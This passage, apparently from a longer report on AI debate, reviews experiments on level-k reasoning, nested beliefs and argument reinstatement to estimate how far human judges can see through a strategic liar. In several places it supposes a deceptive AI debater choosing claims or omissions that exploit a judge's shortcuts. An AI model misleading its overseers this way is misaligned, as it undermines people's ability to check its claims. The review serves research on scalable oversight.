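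Forty-three of the 88 students made exactly the guess predicted by one of the rules in at least seven of the 16 games. Costa-Gomes and Crawford then used statistics to classify the others. They assumed that each student followed one rule but sometimes made errors, and found the rule that made the student's guesses most likely. This procedure assigns everyone a rule, including students who may not have followed any rule on the list.

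To check whether their list of rules was missing one, they compared each student's guesses with those of all the others. If a group's guesses were closer to one another than to those predicted by any listed rule, that would suggest a missing rule. They also used records of what the students had looked up. The limits and targets were hidden on the screen until a student opened them, except in one session of 17 students. These lookups can help show which rule a student followed, because a level-2 player, for instance, needs to know her partner's target, while a level-1 player does not.

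| Rule | Students with exact guesses in at least 7 games | Best statistical fit | After the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 29 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Other rules | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| No clear rule | 45 | 0 | 33 |

Level 1 is the most common rule under every method, but its share ranges from 23 to 49 percent. After the checks, almost no one is still classified as Level 3. Ten students still appear to have followed the equilibrium rule, so the pattern differs from the Poisson formula, which implies that the number of people simply falls with each step. A few people either know a general method for solving such games or find one.

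### The 11–20 game

People might stop after a few steps in guessing games because the arithmetic is awkward or the starting point is unclear. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) tried to remove both obstacles. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

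The obvious request is 20, which Arad and Rubinstein treat as level 0. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 20, so she asks for 19 and hopes to receive 39. A level-2 player asks for 18 and a level-3 player for 17. A player can choose this way without being certain about the other, since asking for 18 is best whenever she thinks the other is more than 52.5 percent likely to ask for 19.

Of 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, 6 percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18, 32 percent for 17, and the remaining 20 percent for 16 or less. The students also had to write down their reasons, and most of those who asked for 16 or less said they had guessed, although their requests could in theory reflect four to nine steps of reasoning. Only one described a fourth step. Nearly all the students who asked for 18 or 19, and 77 percent of those who asked for 17, explained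 their choice by level-k reasoning.

Reasoning three steps also earned the most. Given the requests the students made, asking for 17 earned an average of about 23 shekels (17 plus a 30 percent chance of the bonus). Asking for 16 earned about 22.4, and asking for 20 earned 20. The students who stopped at level 3 had little reason to go on, so their choices do not show that they could not take a fourth step.

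Arad and Rubinstein also tried two variants on other students from the same courses. In one, with 72 students, a player who asked for 20 could win the bonus if the other player asked for 11. In the other, with 53 students, every number below 20 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, so a further step of reasoning cost no money. Neither change makes the reasoning harder, but both draw attention to 20, and the students took fewer steps.

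| Request | Level | Original game | 20 can win the bonus | Further steps cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |

The share at levels 2 and 3 fell from 62 percent to about 30 percent, probably because students expected more people to choose 20 and responded by choosing 19. A small change in what seems obvious to everyone can therefore halve a population's measured depth.

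Statistical fits to these choices also need careful interpretation. A model with levels 0 to 3 puts 43 percent of the students at level 3, although only 32 percent asked for 17. The model also assumes that people choose at random 32 percent of the time, and the 43 percent applies only to their other choices. Fitting the Poisson model to the same data gives t = 2.36, which would put 68 percent of the students at level 2 or higher.

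Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, repeated the experiment and again found very limited depth.

### Ring games

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) measures depth by orders of rationality, which doesn't require specifying what a level-0 player does. A first-order rational player makes the best choice given some belief about the others. A second-order rational player also believes that the others are first-order rational, a third-order rational player believes that they are second-order rational, and so on.

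In a ring game, the players form a circle, and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and that of one neighbour. Every player can see all the payoffs. A blog post about the experiment, *Identifying high-order rationality*, gives the following example payoffs.

| Player's choice | Neighbour chooses A | Neighbour chooses B | Neighbour chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 18 |
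| C | 0 | 16 | 16 |

No option here is always best for the player, so she needs to predict her neighbour's choice. If the neighbour's own payoffs make A the best choice whatever anyone else does, a player who notices this chooses A and gets 20. If the neighbour's payoffs change so that C is always best, the player should switch to B and get 18. A player who treats her neighbour's choice as random compares the row averages of 14, 12 and 10.7 and chooses A both times.

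Kneeland's subjects played two rings of four people, once in each position, for a total of eight games. Only the fourth player has an option that is always best, and the two rings differ only in that player's payoffs. A subject who changes her choice between the rings only in the fourth position is first-order rational. One who also changes it in the third position has taken account of the fourth player's incentives and is second-order rational. Changing in the second position requires third-order rationality, and changing in the first requires fourth-order.

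The method assumes that people who reason to a given order do not respond to payoff changes further round the ring. This is weaker than assuming random choice at level 0, because it leaves open what people do when they are not reasoning.

Kneeland found that 93 percent of her subjects were at least first-order rational, 71 percent at least second-order, 44 percent at least third-order and 22 percent at least fourth-order. In her doctoral thesis, *Bounded rationality in games*, she also tested whether people's beliefs about one another were consistent. No subject met all the conditions that would guarantee equilibrium play, more likely because their beliefs were inconsistent than because their choices were irrational.

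Orders of rationality also help compare games with debates. A judge who reasons that an opponent would have exposed a false claim assumes that the opponent makes sensible choices to try to win, which requires second-order rationality. This corresponds to level 2 in the guessing game, because a level-1 guesser expects the others to choose at random and so assumes nothing about their aims. Someone at level 1 in the guessing game has therefore not shown the reasoning this judge needs, even though the inference is only the first step up from taking statements at face value. A judge needs something closer to level 3 to allow for a liar who chooses claims that the opponent will probably miss.

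### Why the estimates differ

The table below compares the shares of people who reach levels 2 and 3 in the main experiments. For ring games, it uses second- and third-order rationality. For the 16 guessing games, students who followed the equilibrium rule count as reaching both levels, and those who followed other rules or no clear rule count as reaching neither.

| Source of the estimate | Level 2 or more | Level 3 or more |
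|---|---|---|
| Poisson formula of Camerer and colleagues, t = 1.5 | 44% | 19% |
| 16 guessing games, Costa-Gomes and Crawford, after the checks | 28% | 13% |
| The same games, best statistical fit | 42% | 19% |
| 11–20 game, Arad and Rubinstein, original version | 62% | 32% |
| 11–20 game, the two variants | 30–32% | 9–10% |
| Ring games, Kneeland | 71% | 44% |

Most of these people were university students, so differences between the subjects probably explain less than differences between the games. A ring game shows each player exactly whose payoffs matter to her, which may prompt her to think about them. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that a game's structure can distort the measured order of rationality enough to invalidate the measurement. They propose a modified ring game to reduce this distortion.

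The assumption about level 0 can also make players appear to reason at higher levels than they do. In a hide-and-seek game, one player picks a place to hide something and another picks a place to look. Arad and Rubinstein describe an analysis that, given its assumptions about level 0, placed many players at levels 3 and 4. Another researcher, Stefan Penczynski, studied the arguments players gave for their choices and found that the players began from different starting points and only a few took more than two steps from there.

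A debate has no obvious starting point equivalent to the number 50. Costa-Gomes and Crawford observe that informal writing on deception tends to start from a truthful speaker or a credulous listener. These seem more natural starting points for a debate than random statements, but judges may not all start from the same one. If one judge begins by trusting both debaters and another by trusting neither, they could reach different verdicts after the same number of reasoning steps.

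The level-k model also works better in some settings than in others. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that the model's predictive power changed considerably with how much players gained from matching one another and with whether they all had the same information. In AI debate, the debaters usually know far more than the judge, so results from games in which everyone sees the same payoffs may be a poor guide.

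Players also change levels as they gain practice in a game. *On the beliefs off the path* estimates that they tend to advance from level 1 to level 2 and then to equilibrium, but fall back to level 1 when they see opponents depart from equilibrium. The estimated long-run shares are 3 percent at level 0, 17 percent at level 1, 38 percent at level 2 and 43 percent in equilibrium.

Even when the level-k model predicts a person's choices well, that person may not have reasoned as the model describes. *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice* (Stewart, Gächter and colleagues, 2015) tracked the eyes of 54 students as they played games with two options for each player. The model predicts where people at each level should look. A level-1 player needs only her own payoffs. A level-2 player should first study the other player's payoffs to predict that player's choice, and then compare her own two payoffs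 for that case.

The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models fitted the students' choices well, but they did not explain the eye movements or the time each choice took. Students took longer when the payoffs were more evenly balanced, and their gaze gradually settled on the option they chose. Their choices were also strongly related to how often they looked from one payoff to another, even when the comparison had no strategic use. Stewart and colleagues conclude that people gather evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead, much as they do when choosing between gambles or snacks. Some of the students whose choices looked like level 2 may never have worked out what the other player expected.

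## Whether measured depth is a fixed limit

A player may reason at a low level in a guessing game because her ability is limited or because she expects the other players to reason little. In AI debate, a judge who stopped early because she took the debaters to be simple might reason further once she learned how capable they are, but a judge who has reached her limit may miss a careful liar's plan even if someone warns her about it.

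### Changing the opponents

One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the game the same and change the opponents. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, ran the two-thirds game with 329 undergraduates. Some played against one another in groups of eight. Others played against seven economics graduate students who had training in such games, and a third set played against seven computers that chose numbers at random. Nobody can outthink a random computer, so anyone capable of one step should guess about 32 in the third version. (The figure is slightly below 33.3 because the player's own guess counts towards the average.)

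The table uses Nagel's ranges of guesses around each level. Many guesses fall outside all of them.

| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 49% | – | – | – |
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

About half the students reached level 1 or higher against every kind of opponent, but they reasoned more steps against the graduate students. Against the computers, 51 percent of students guessed outside the range from 30 to 37, even though beliefs about other people could not have held them back. Agranov and colleagues conclude that these students cannot reason even one step. That may be too harsh, since some could have misread a task that took less than ten minutes. The result still suggests that many people fail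 at the calculation before they consider what someone else thinks.

Another 54 students each made eight guesses, one for each mix of opponents from seven computers to seven graduate students. As gradusates replaced computers, 43 percent of the students steadily lowered their guesses, from an average of 34 to an average of 16. Another 44 percent raised and lowered theirs with no clear pattern and averaged about 45 throughout. For the whole group, the estimate of t, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, rose from 0.81 against seven computers to 1.62 against seven graduates. Because the same students made all eight guesses and learned nothing in between, t partly measures what people think of their opponents.

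Experts respond to their opponents too. Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied experienced players who knew a strategy that was certain to win. They were more likely to abandon it for a chance at a higher payoff when they knew or inferred that their opponent was inexperienced. An observer who saw only their choices might have concluded that they did not understand the game.

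People may also form these beliefs from little evidence. In Bose and Sgroi (2022), *The role of personality beliefs and “small talk” in strategic behaviour*, 168 of the 338 participants chatted online with a partner for four minutes before either knew what games would follow. Participants who thought their partner was about as extraverted as themselves chose higher levels in the 11–20 game, apparently because they expected the partner to think as they did. The way a debater talks might likewise affect how much strategy a judge expects from it.

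### Ability and belief in ring games

Telling people that an opponent is clever lets them decide what "clever" means. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) avoids this problem by changing the order of moves in a ring game. Suppose Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice, Bob's depends on Charlie's, and Charlie has an option that is always best for him. If all three choose at once and Ann ignores Charlie's payoffs, she may have failed to follow the chain, or she may have doubted that Bob would follow it. In the second version, Bob sees Charlie's choice before making his own, so Ann no longer has to trust Bob to predict Charlie's choice. If she still ignores Charlie's payoffs, Jin concludes that she has reached the limit of her reasoning.

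In the experiment, 184 participants played in rings of four. Jin classified 50 of them as level 2 and 39 as level 3 when everyone moved at once. Among the level-2 players, 21 had reached their limit and 21 could go further. Among the level-3 players, the counts were 20 and 15. The other 12 fit neither description. Limited ability therefore explains 41 of the 77 clear cases, and low expectations of others explain 36. The published version, Jin (2021), also concludes that more than half of the level-2 and level-3 players had reached their limit.

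As a check, participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Among level-2 players, those who could reason beyond level 2 scored much better than those who could not. The differences were not significant among players at level 3 or higher.

Jin's test measures whether Ann can see how the payoffs connect and find her best choice. She does not have to imagine what Bob thinks about Charlie when Bob cannot see him, which requires another layer of belief. Some people who passed might fail at that, so the test gives only a minimum for the share of players who are limited in reasoning about other minds.

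Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, point out that a person can think hard about an opponent without believing that the opponent is rational. In their example, a lawyer who has faced the opposing lawyer before may expect that lawyer to make poor choices, and plan accordingly.

In one example, a player knows that one option is always best for his opponent. He thinks there is a four-in-five chance that she will choose it, and a one-in-five chance that she will follow a private rule and pick an option that can pay her lucky number, 6. One of his own options pays 16 in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 13.2. Another pays 14 in the first case and 20 in the second, an average of 15.2, so he chooses that one. Measured by orders of rationality, he looks like someone who has not thought about his opponent's incentives,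 even though he has considered two ways she might choose.

To detect such reasoning, Friedenberg and Kneeland had 295 students at University College London play pairs of ring games. The two games in a pair differed only in the labels on one player's options. Students who thought the others chose without any method would have no reason to treat the two games differently. Those who changed their choices must have been thinking about how the others decide, even if the changes didn't make sense against rational opponents.

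Of the 267 students whose choices fitted the analysis, 49 percent reached only the first order of rationality. But when reasoning about what methods others use, 50 percent reached the fourth order, the highest the games could detect. Sixty percent scored higher on this second measure than on the first, so limited ability could not explain their low order of rationality. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, had earlier found the same kind of gap in data from Kneeland's original ring games.

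Students who doubted other people's rationality also had higher expected earnings. Among students who reached the fourth order in reasoning about methods, the 44 who played as if everyone were rational could expect £13.31 on average, given how the others actually chose, compared with £14.61 for the 89 who did not.

Jin's results and those of Friedenberg and Kneeland are easier to reconcile than they look. Jin's test assumes Ann expects Bob to choose sensibly once he has seen Charlie's move. If she thought Bob might follow some odd rule, she could fail the test without having reached a limit. Friedenberg and Kneeland, meanwhile, do not show that the 40 percent of students without a gap could have gone further. Probably many people cannot take another step in these games and many others see no reason to.

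People also do not always act on their beliefs. Jin describes one experiment in which only 66 percent of choices matched participants' stated beliefs, and another in which most choices were one step below those beliefs. A judge could therefore say that a debater is probably hiding something and still rule as if it were not.

### Depth as a choice

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2016) treats depth as the result of a trade-off, in which people act as if they take another step of reasoning only when its benefit outweighs the mental effort. The benefit depends on the payoffs in the game, and the effort depends on the person's ability.

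The 11–20 game gives an illustration, with invented figures for effort. A player who lowers her request by one gains 19 shekels if her last guess about the other player was right, because she wins the 20-shekel bonus and gives up one shekel. Suppose her first two steps are easy, the third takes effort she values at 15 shekels, and the fourth takes effort she values at 50. With only 19 shekels to gain from each step, she stops after three. If the bonus rises to 80 shekels, a correct step gains her 79, so the fourth becomes worthwhile.

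Her request may still not reveal how far she has reasoned. If she has taken three steps but thinks the other player takes only one, she asks for 18, the level-2 request. If someone then raises the other player's bonus, she may lower her request because she expects him to think harder, even though her own stakes are the same. She cannot lower it this way if she has already reached her limit. In Alaoui and Penta's experiment, players chose higher levels when the stakes rose and also responded to information about their opponents.

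On this account, the depth of a judge's reasoning can vary from debate to debate. A judge who earns a bonus for correct verdicts may take a step that a judge on a flat fee would skip, and a judge may skip that step late in the day, when concentrating is harder. But a bonus can't get judges to take steps that are beyond their ability.

### The same person in different games

If a person's level were a stable trait, her level in one game would help predict her level in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2014), using four "undercutting" games, which resemble the 11–20 game, and six guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment.

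In both the undercutting games and the guessing games, the overall distribution of levels looked much like that in earlier studies. But a person's level in one family of games did not correlate with their level in the other. If Ann reached a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, she was no more likely than he was to reach the higher level in the guessing games. Levels were moderately stable within the undercutting family but not stable at all within the guessing family.

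Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several ways of approaching an unfamiliar game, including level-k reasoning, and instructions may affect which one they use. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and tested whether participants could work out a best response before the games began, which may have prompted more of them to reason in levels. But Georganas and colleagues found that levels varied a good deal between games even in that earlier data.

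Agranov and colleagues offer a less interesting explanation. If nearly half of all players answer erratically, as in their experiment, levels will fail to carry over from one game to another. Beliefs could also be responsible, since a player may expect different things of her opponent in different games.

Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, tested such explanations. They used five classes of game, with four closely related games in each. One class was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount from 110 to 200, in steps of ten, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the player with the lower one also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty. Each player has her own figure for the bonus and penalty, either 20 or 80, and both players know both figures.

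A level-1 player expects a random claim from her rival. Her best claim is 160 or 170 if her own figure is 20, and 110 if it is 80, whatever the rival's figure is. A level-2 player tries to claim ten less than a level-1 rival would, so she responds to the rival's figure and ignores her own. Cooper and colleagues varied the two figures separately, so they could identify a player's level by which figure affected her claims, without relying on a statistical model.

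In an earlier version of their study, Cooper and colleagues report that only about 20 percent of participants clearly played at one level, either level 1 or level 2, throughout a given class of games. Almost nobody kept to one level across three classes. Their statistical model, which allowed for mistakes, classified 89 percent of participants as switching between levels: 43 percent from game to game and 46 percent only between classes.

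Beliefs about other people seem unlikely to change between games this similar. Confusion is also an unlikely cause of the switching. The last games in each session had many options that no sensible player would choose, and participants rarely chose them, even though they were probably tired by then. Participants who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning chose higher levels more often, but were no more consistent. The 2024 version suggests that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of acting on unknown odds, may account for the switching.

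A group's average behaviour was much easier to predict. After fitting their model to four classes of game, Cooper and colleagues could predict the distribution of choices in the fifth quite well. Testing a sample of judges might therefore show roughly how many people in a similar group will take a second step, but be little help in predicting which ones.

### Practice and training

Feedback can teach people to reason further, but what they learn depends on the games they practise. In *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* (Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues, 2025), 244 participants played 45 games against a computer that always made the equilibrium choice. In the simplest games, the participant had an option that was always best. In the next kind, the computer had such an option, and the participant had to predict it. The hardest kind required a belief about what the opponent believed. One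 of the participant's options was always worse than another, and once the computer ruled it out, the computer had one best choice, to which the participant had to respond.

Participants first played 15 games that mixed all three kinds. They then practised on 15 games of a single kind, with some of them shown the computer's choices, and finally played another 15 mixed games. Only participants who scored high on cognitive reflection learned the hardest games from feedback or applied what they had learned to more complex ones. A high score did not stop participants from using a method they had learned in games where it no longer worked. Judges could make the same mistake if they learn how far to trust silence from one set of debaters and then face another.

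Rineke Verbrugge and colleagues studied a more direct approach, step-by-step training, using "marble drop", a game in which two players take turns deciding whether to let a marble roll on or fall into a bin, and each wants it to end in a different bin. To choose well on the first turn, a player must work out what the opponent will expect her to do on the third. The training starts with games that involve only the player's own decision, adds an opponent whose move she has to predict, and then adds the opponent's prediction of her next move. Zonca and colleagues list this work among the studies in which people's strategic reasoning improved.

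The gain makes it less likely that untrained performance is a fixed limit. But marble drop shows every possible outcome on the screen and makes clear what each player wants. A judge who has learned to work backwards from the bins would still have to recognise that a debater's omission in an argument about tax law or medicine poses a similar problem.

### Whether people carry out the steps

The eye-tracking experiment by Stewart and colleagues showed that changes in people's choices do not prove they are reasoning through more steps. Other studies that recorded what players looked at had mixed results.

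Stewart and colleagues review several experiments that recorded both players' choices and how they searched for information. In an earlier experiment with hidden payoffs by Costa-Gomes and others, choices and searches were most consistent with levels 1 and 2. Participants who had first received lessons in game theory made more comparisons between the payoffs of different actions as they searched, so untrained players do not seem to use the methods that game theorists teach. In another experiment, on learning in repeated games, level-k models best explained eye movements, but models in which players simply adapt to past results best explained choices.

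These studies usually assume that people look at a number again when they need it instead of remembering it, and that when they look at two numbers in a row, they are comparing them. If so, the order of a player's glances should show her level. A level-3 player, for example, should look at her own payoffs first, then her opponent's, and then her own again. But a player who looks at everything several times can produce that order by accident.

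The most relevant result for debate comes from a game in which a sender knows the true state of the world and a receiver does not. Senders spent too much time looking at the true state and failed to take the receiver's point of view. People who know a fact apparently find it hard to reason like someone who does not. A debate judge has the opposite task of working out what better-informed debaters would do with facts she cannot see, and studies of senders cannot show how well she would do it.

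### Predicting how someone will judge

A high level in a laboratory game shows that a person can reason through that many steps when the payoffs are in front of her, unless she reached her choice some other way. A low level is weaker evidence of her limit, because she may have expected the other players to reason poorly or thought the stakes too small to justify the effort. Those reasons may not apply when she judges a debate.

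How deeply a judge reasons may depend a good deal on her opinion of the debaters. A judge who thinks of an AI system as a machine that reports what it has computed has no reason to look for strategy in its statements. Telling her that training rewarded the system for winning might affect her as facing graduate students affected participants in Agranov and colleagues' experiment. But nearly half of those participants responded erratically to changes in their opponents. Georganas and colleagues also found that only some people adjusted their choices against stronger opponents, and that neither a person's level nor her score on tests of intelligence and strategic reasoning predicted whether she would.

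Selecting judges by their guesses in the two-thirds game, or giving the hardest debates to those who scored highest in it, would therefore be unwise. If the ranking of players changes from one number game to another, it is unlikely to hold for arguments in ordinary language. A better test would use debates whose answers the experimenters know, and would vary the difficulty of the facts separately from how carefully the liar chooses what to say. A judge who does well until the liar becomes careful probably lacks the second step, at least for debates of that kind.

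## How well people follow nested beliefs and nested rebuttals

In the guessing game, players have to think of every step themselves, and most stop after one to three. A debate judge often hears the steps from someone else. When Alice says that Bob avoids discussing cost because he expects her reply, the judge only has to understand the claim and decide whether to believe it. Tests of how well people follow such statements may therefore be a better guide to judging than games.

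Psychologists have tested whether people can track beliefs about beliefs in stories. Other researchers have tested whether people accept an argument again after someone refutes an objection to it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and want. Psychologists call the depth of a nested belief its order, so "Ann thinks that Bob believes that Carol wants to leave" is third order. Some researchers also count the person taking the test, which makes every order one higher.

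Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall designed the most widely used test of nested beliefs in 1998 and gave it to 77 undergraduates. The students heard short stories about social situations, then answered questions about the facts and about what the characters thought. Van Duijn (2016) recounts in *The lazy mindreader* that errors on the questions about thoughts rose steeply at the highest levels of nesting, while errors on the factual questions did not. Forgetting the stories should have raised errors on both, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

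O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) report in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* that the rise in errors came after the fourth order, but they also found faults in the questions. Of 50 questions about thoughts, 13 combined several shorter claims in one sentence. For example, a question about what Simon imagined Betty wanted and what he imagined Edward wanted would count as fourth order, though answering it never requires following more than two minds at a time. Another seven questions had no answer in the story. The questions about thoughts also had more complicated grammar than the factual ones, so some of the extra errors may have come from the wording.

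O'Grady and colleagues wrote four new stories and filmed each one twice, once with actors and once with a narrator. Sixty-six students at the University of Edinburgh watched a story as often as they liked, then chose which of two short clips was consistent with it. The clips might differ only in whether Stephen knew that Elaine knew how Bernard felt. Other questions used equally long chains that involved no mental states, such as the ball that belongs to Portia's dog.

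The students chose correctly about 90 percent of the time, and their accuracy did not fall significantly between the first order and the seventh. They did about as well on the questions about minds as on the others. But they became less confident as the order rose.

Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* that people were reaching the right answers without following the whole chain. They examined a ninth-order statement from an earlier test by Oesch and Dunbar. It described what three housemates believed about one another's beliefs about a shopping list, and it was false. A reader who gets lost might consider only the first few minds in the chain, or only the last few. Of the 16 ways to shorten the statement like this, 14 also produce a false statement, so someone who followed only two minds would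 probably get full credit for following nine. Wilson and colleagues found similar problems in more than half of the questions used by Oesch and Dunbar and by O'Grady and colleagues.

They then wrote stories in which most shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors. Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind blows it under the car, but Mary doesn't notice. Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, and Gran, who goes with her, suggests Mum's study instead. Mary and Peter leave it in the living room, and Peter later hides it in his bedroom. The answer changes with each person added to the chain, up to the fifth-order question of where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks the drawing is.

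| Chain of beliefs | Place |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | Mum's study |
| Dad thinks that Gran thinks | The kitchen |
| Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks | Under the car |
| Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks | Behind the bush |
| Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks | The box |

Participants chose from seven places, so a guess would be wrong 86 percent of the time. In the first experiment, the same 66 people answered fifth-order questions about two older stories and two new ones. They did well on the older stories and hardly better than chance on the new ones. A second group, who saw only the new stories, did no better.

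Wilson and colleagues gave a third group as much help as they could. They offered £10 for a perfect score, encouraged people to take their time and use pen and paper, and had them work up to the fifth order one mind at a time. The error rate fell to 55 percent. Even then, most people could answer the first- and second-order questions about both stories, but not the higher-order ones.

| Test | Order | Errors | Errors from guessing |
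|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, O'Grady and colleagues | 1 to 7 | About 10% | 50% |
| Older stories, Wilson and colleagues | 5 | 20% | 86% |
| New stories, same people | 5 | 83% | 86% |
| New stories, second group | 5 | 85% | 86% |
| New stories, with payment and help | 5 | 55% | 86% |

Shortcuts probably explain most of the gap between the older and newer results. Forgetting does not, because participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiments could reread the story while answering. Length is not the main reason either, since the garden story is only a few words longer than the older stories. The students' falling confidence in O'Grady and colleagues' experiment also fits the shortcut explanation, as they may have sensed they were losing track even when they chose correctly.

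Working memory is still likely to matter, because each extra mind multiplies the possibilities. Wilson and colleagues give a formula for the number of combinations of beliefs when A people can each believe one of L things and the chain has R minds:

AL × (AL − L)^(R−1)

With two people and two possible beliefs, there are 4 combinations at the first order and 64 at the fifth. With three people, as in a debate with two debaters and a judge, there are 6 at the first order, 24 at the second and 96 at the third. People do not have to consider every combination to answer a question, but a careful check quickly becomes impractical as the order rises.

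A question's difficulty also depends on the story, not only on the question's order. With payment and help, 19 of 30 people answered the fifth-order question about the garden correctly, but only 8 of 30 answered the one about a longer story set in a kitchen. Many children of five or six can answer second-order questions about very simple stories, while some adults got them wrong in these more crowded ones. A judge who can easily follow "Bob expects Alice to mention the price" in a debate about a holiday may lose track of the same kind of belief in a debate with five contracts and four companies.

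A debater could make nested beliefs easier to follow by introducing them one at a time, as Wilson and colleagues did for their third group. That group was also paid and encouraged, so the researchers could not tell which of the three had helped, but novelists and playwrights also seem to introduce nested beliefs gradually. Short sentences may help too. "Bob has seen the price. He thinks Alice hasn't" is easier to read than a single sentence with the same content.

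Shortcuts might serve a judge well in many debates, as they did in the older stories, but a debater who wants to mislead can look for a case where the judge's shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Story tests also have a narrator everyone can trust, so participants only have to check a statement against what happened in the story. A judge may understand Alice's remark about Bob perfectly and still have no way to check it, so even the lower scores from the newer tests probably overstate how well people could judge such remarks.

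### Restoring an argument after a refutation

A judge can follow a chain of rebuttals without considering anyone's beliefs. Take three arguments about a car that belongs to someone called Alex, from an experiment by Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*:

- The battery is dead, so the car will stop.
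- Alex got a new battery today, so the battery works.
- The garage was closed today, so Alex did not get a new battery.

The new battery undermines the claim that the car will stop, and the closed garage undermines the claim that the battery is new. Since nothing counts against the garage being closed, we should accept that it was, reject the claim that the battery is new, and believe again that the car will stop. Recovering a belief in this way is called reinstatement. In the holiday debate, the expedited passport service reinstates Bali in the same way.

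In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out a general theory of arguments that attack one another. It uses only which arguments attack which, not their content. We accept an argument if we have rejected every argument that attacks it, and reject it if we have accepted at least one that does. In a chain where each new argument attacks the one before, we accept the last argument because nothing attacks it, reject the one before it, and continue alternating back to the start. We therefore accept the opening argument if the chain has an odd number of arguments. A judge could apply this rule on paper to a chain of any length, provided that each attack defeats its target.

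Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They asked 20 people in offices, shopping malls and other public places in Dubai to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). The average rating was 5.9 when people saw only the original argument. It fell to 4.0 when they also saw the attack, and rose to 5.2 when they saw the reply to the attack, which restored about two thirds of the lost confidence.

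This partial recovery may be reasonable. Rahwan and colleagues asked another 18 people to rate the attacking arguments, such as the one about the new battery. The average rating was 5.1 before the reply and 4.1 after it. A rating of 4 means that the conclusion is as likely to be true as false, so people did not think the reply had completely refuted the attack. If Alex might have bought a battery somewhere else, people have reason to be a little less sure that the car will stop.

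In a second experiment, with 47 people, some saw two replies that contradicted each other. Both answered the argument that an animal called Cody could fly because he was a bird. One reply was that Cody was a rabbit, and the other that he was a cat. The original argument, which the bird argument had rebutted, recovered about as much as it did after a single reply. This is logically reasonable, because Cody is not a bird in either case. But a debater who offers both replies must be wrong about one of them, and there is no sign in the ratings that people held the contradiction against the argument it supported. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty.

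*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments* (Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen) repeated the first experiment online with more people. Among the 103 who finished, the average rating was 5.61 for the argument alone and 5.21 after the attack and the reply. This 0.4-point drop was smaller than the 0.7-point drop in Dubai, but still statistically significant.

Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that one objection makes people think of others, which the reply does not answer. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues reasoned that, if so, people who saw all three arguments at once should be less affected. A second group saw them this way and gave an average rating of 5.12, about the same as before. A third group first saw general versions of the arguments, such as the rule that a closed garage cannot change a battery. This group gave higher ratings throughout, but their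 ratings still fell by a similar amount. Rahwan and colleagues' explanation may be wrong, or these changes may not have been enough to stop people thinking of further objections.

Another possibility is that people understood the arguments differently from the experimenters, who assumed that the new battery counts against the dead battery but not the other way round. But a dead battery is also a reason to doubt that the battery is new. When two arguments attack each other, Dung's theory allows more than one consistent position. For example, a person could believe in the new battery and reject the story about the closed garage. An earlier study, *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018), found that some participants did read the attacks as mutual.

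The direction of attack is clearer in some of their materials. In one example, an encyclopaedia from 1972 says that amylase is an enzyme, a research article from 2006 says that it is not, and a Harvard study from 2011 corrects mistakes in the article. Because the study was written to answer the article, most readers would probably see a one-way attack. Debaters could make their rebuttals clearer by saying exactly which claim they reject and why their evidence is better.

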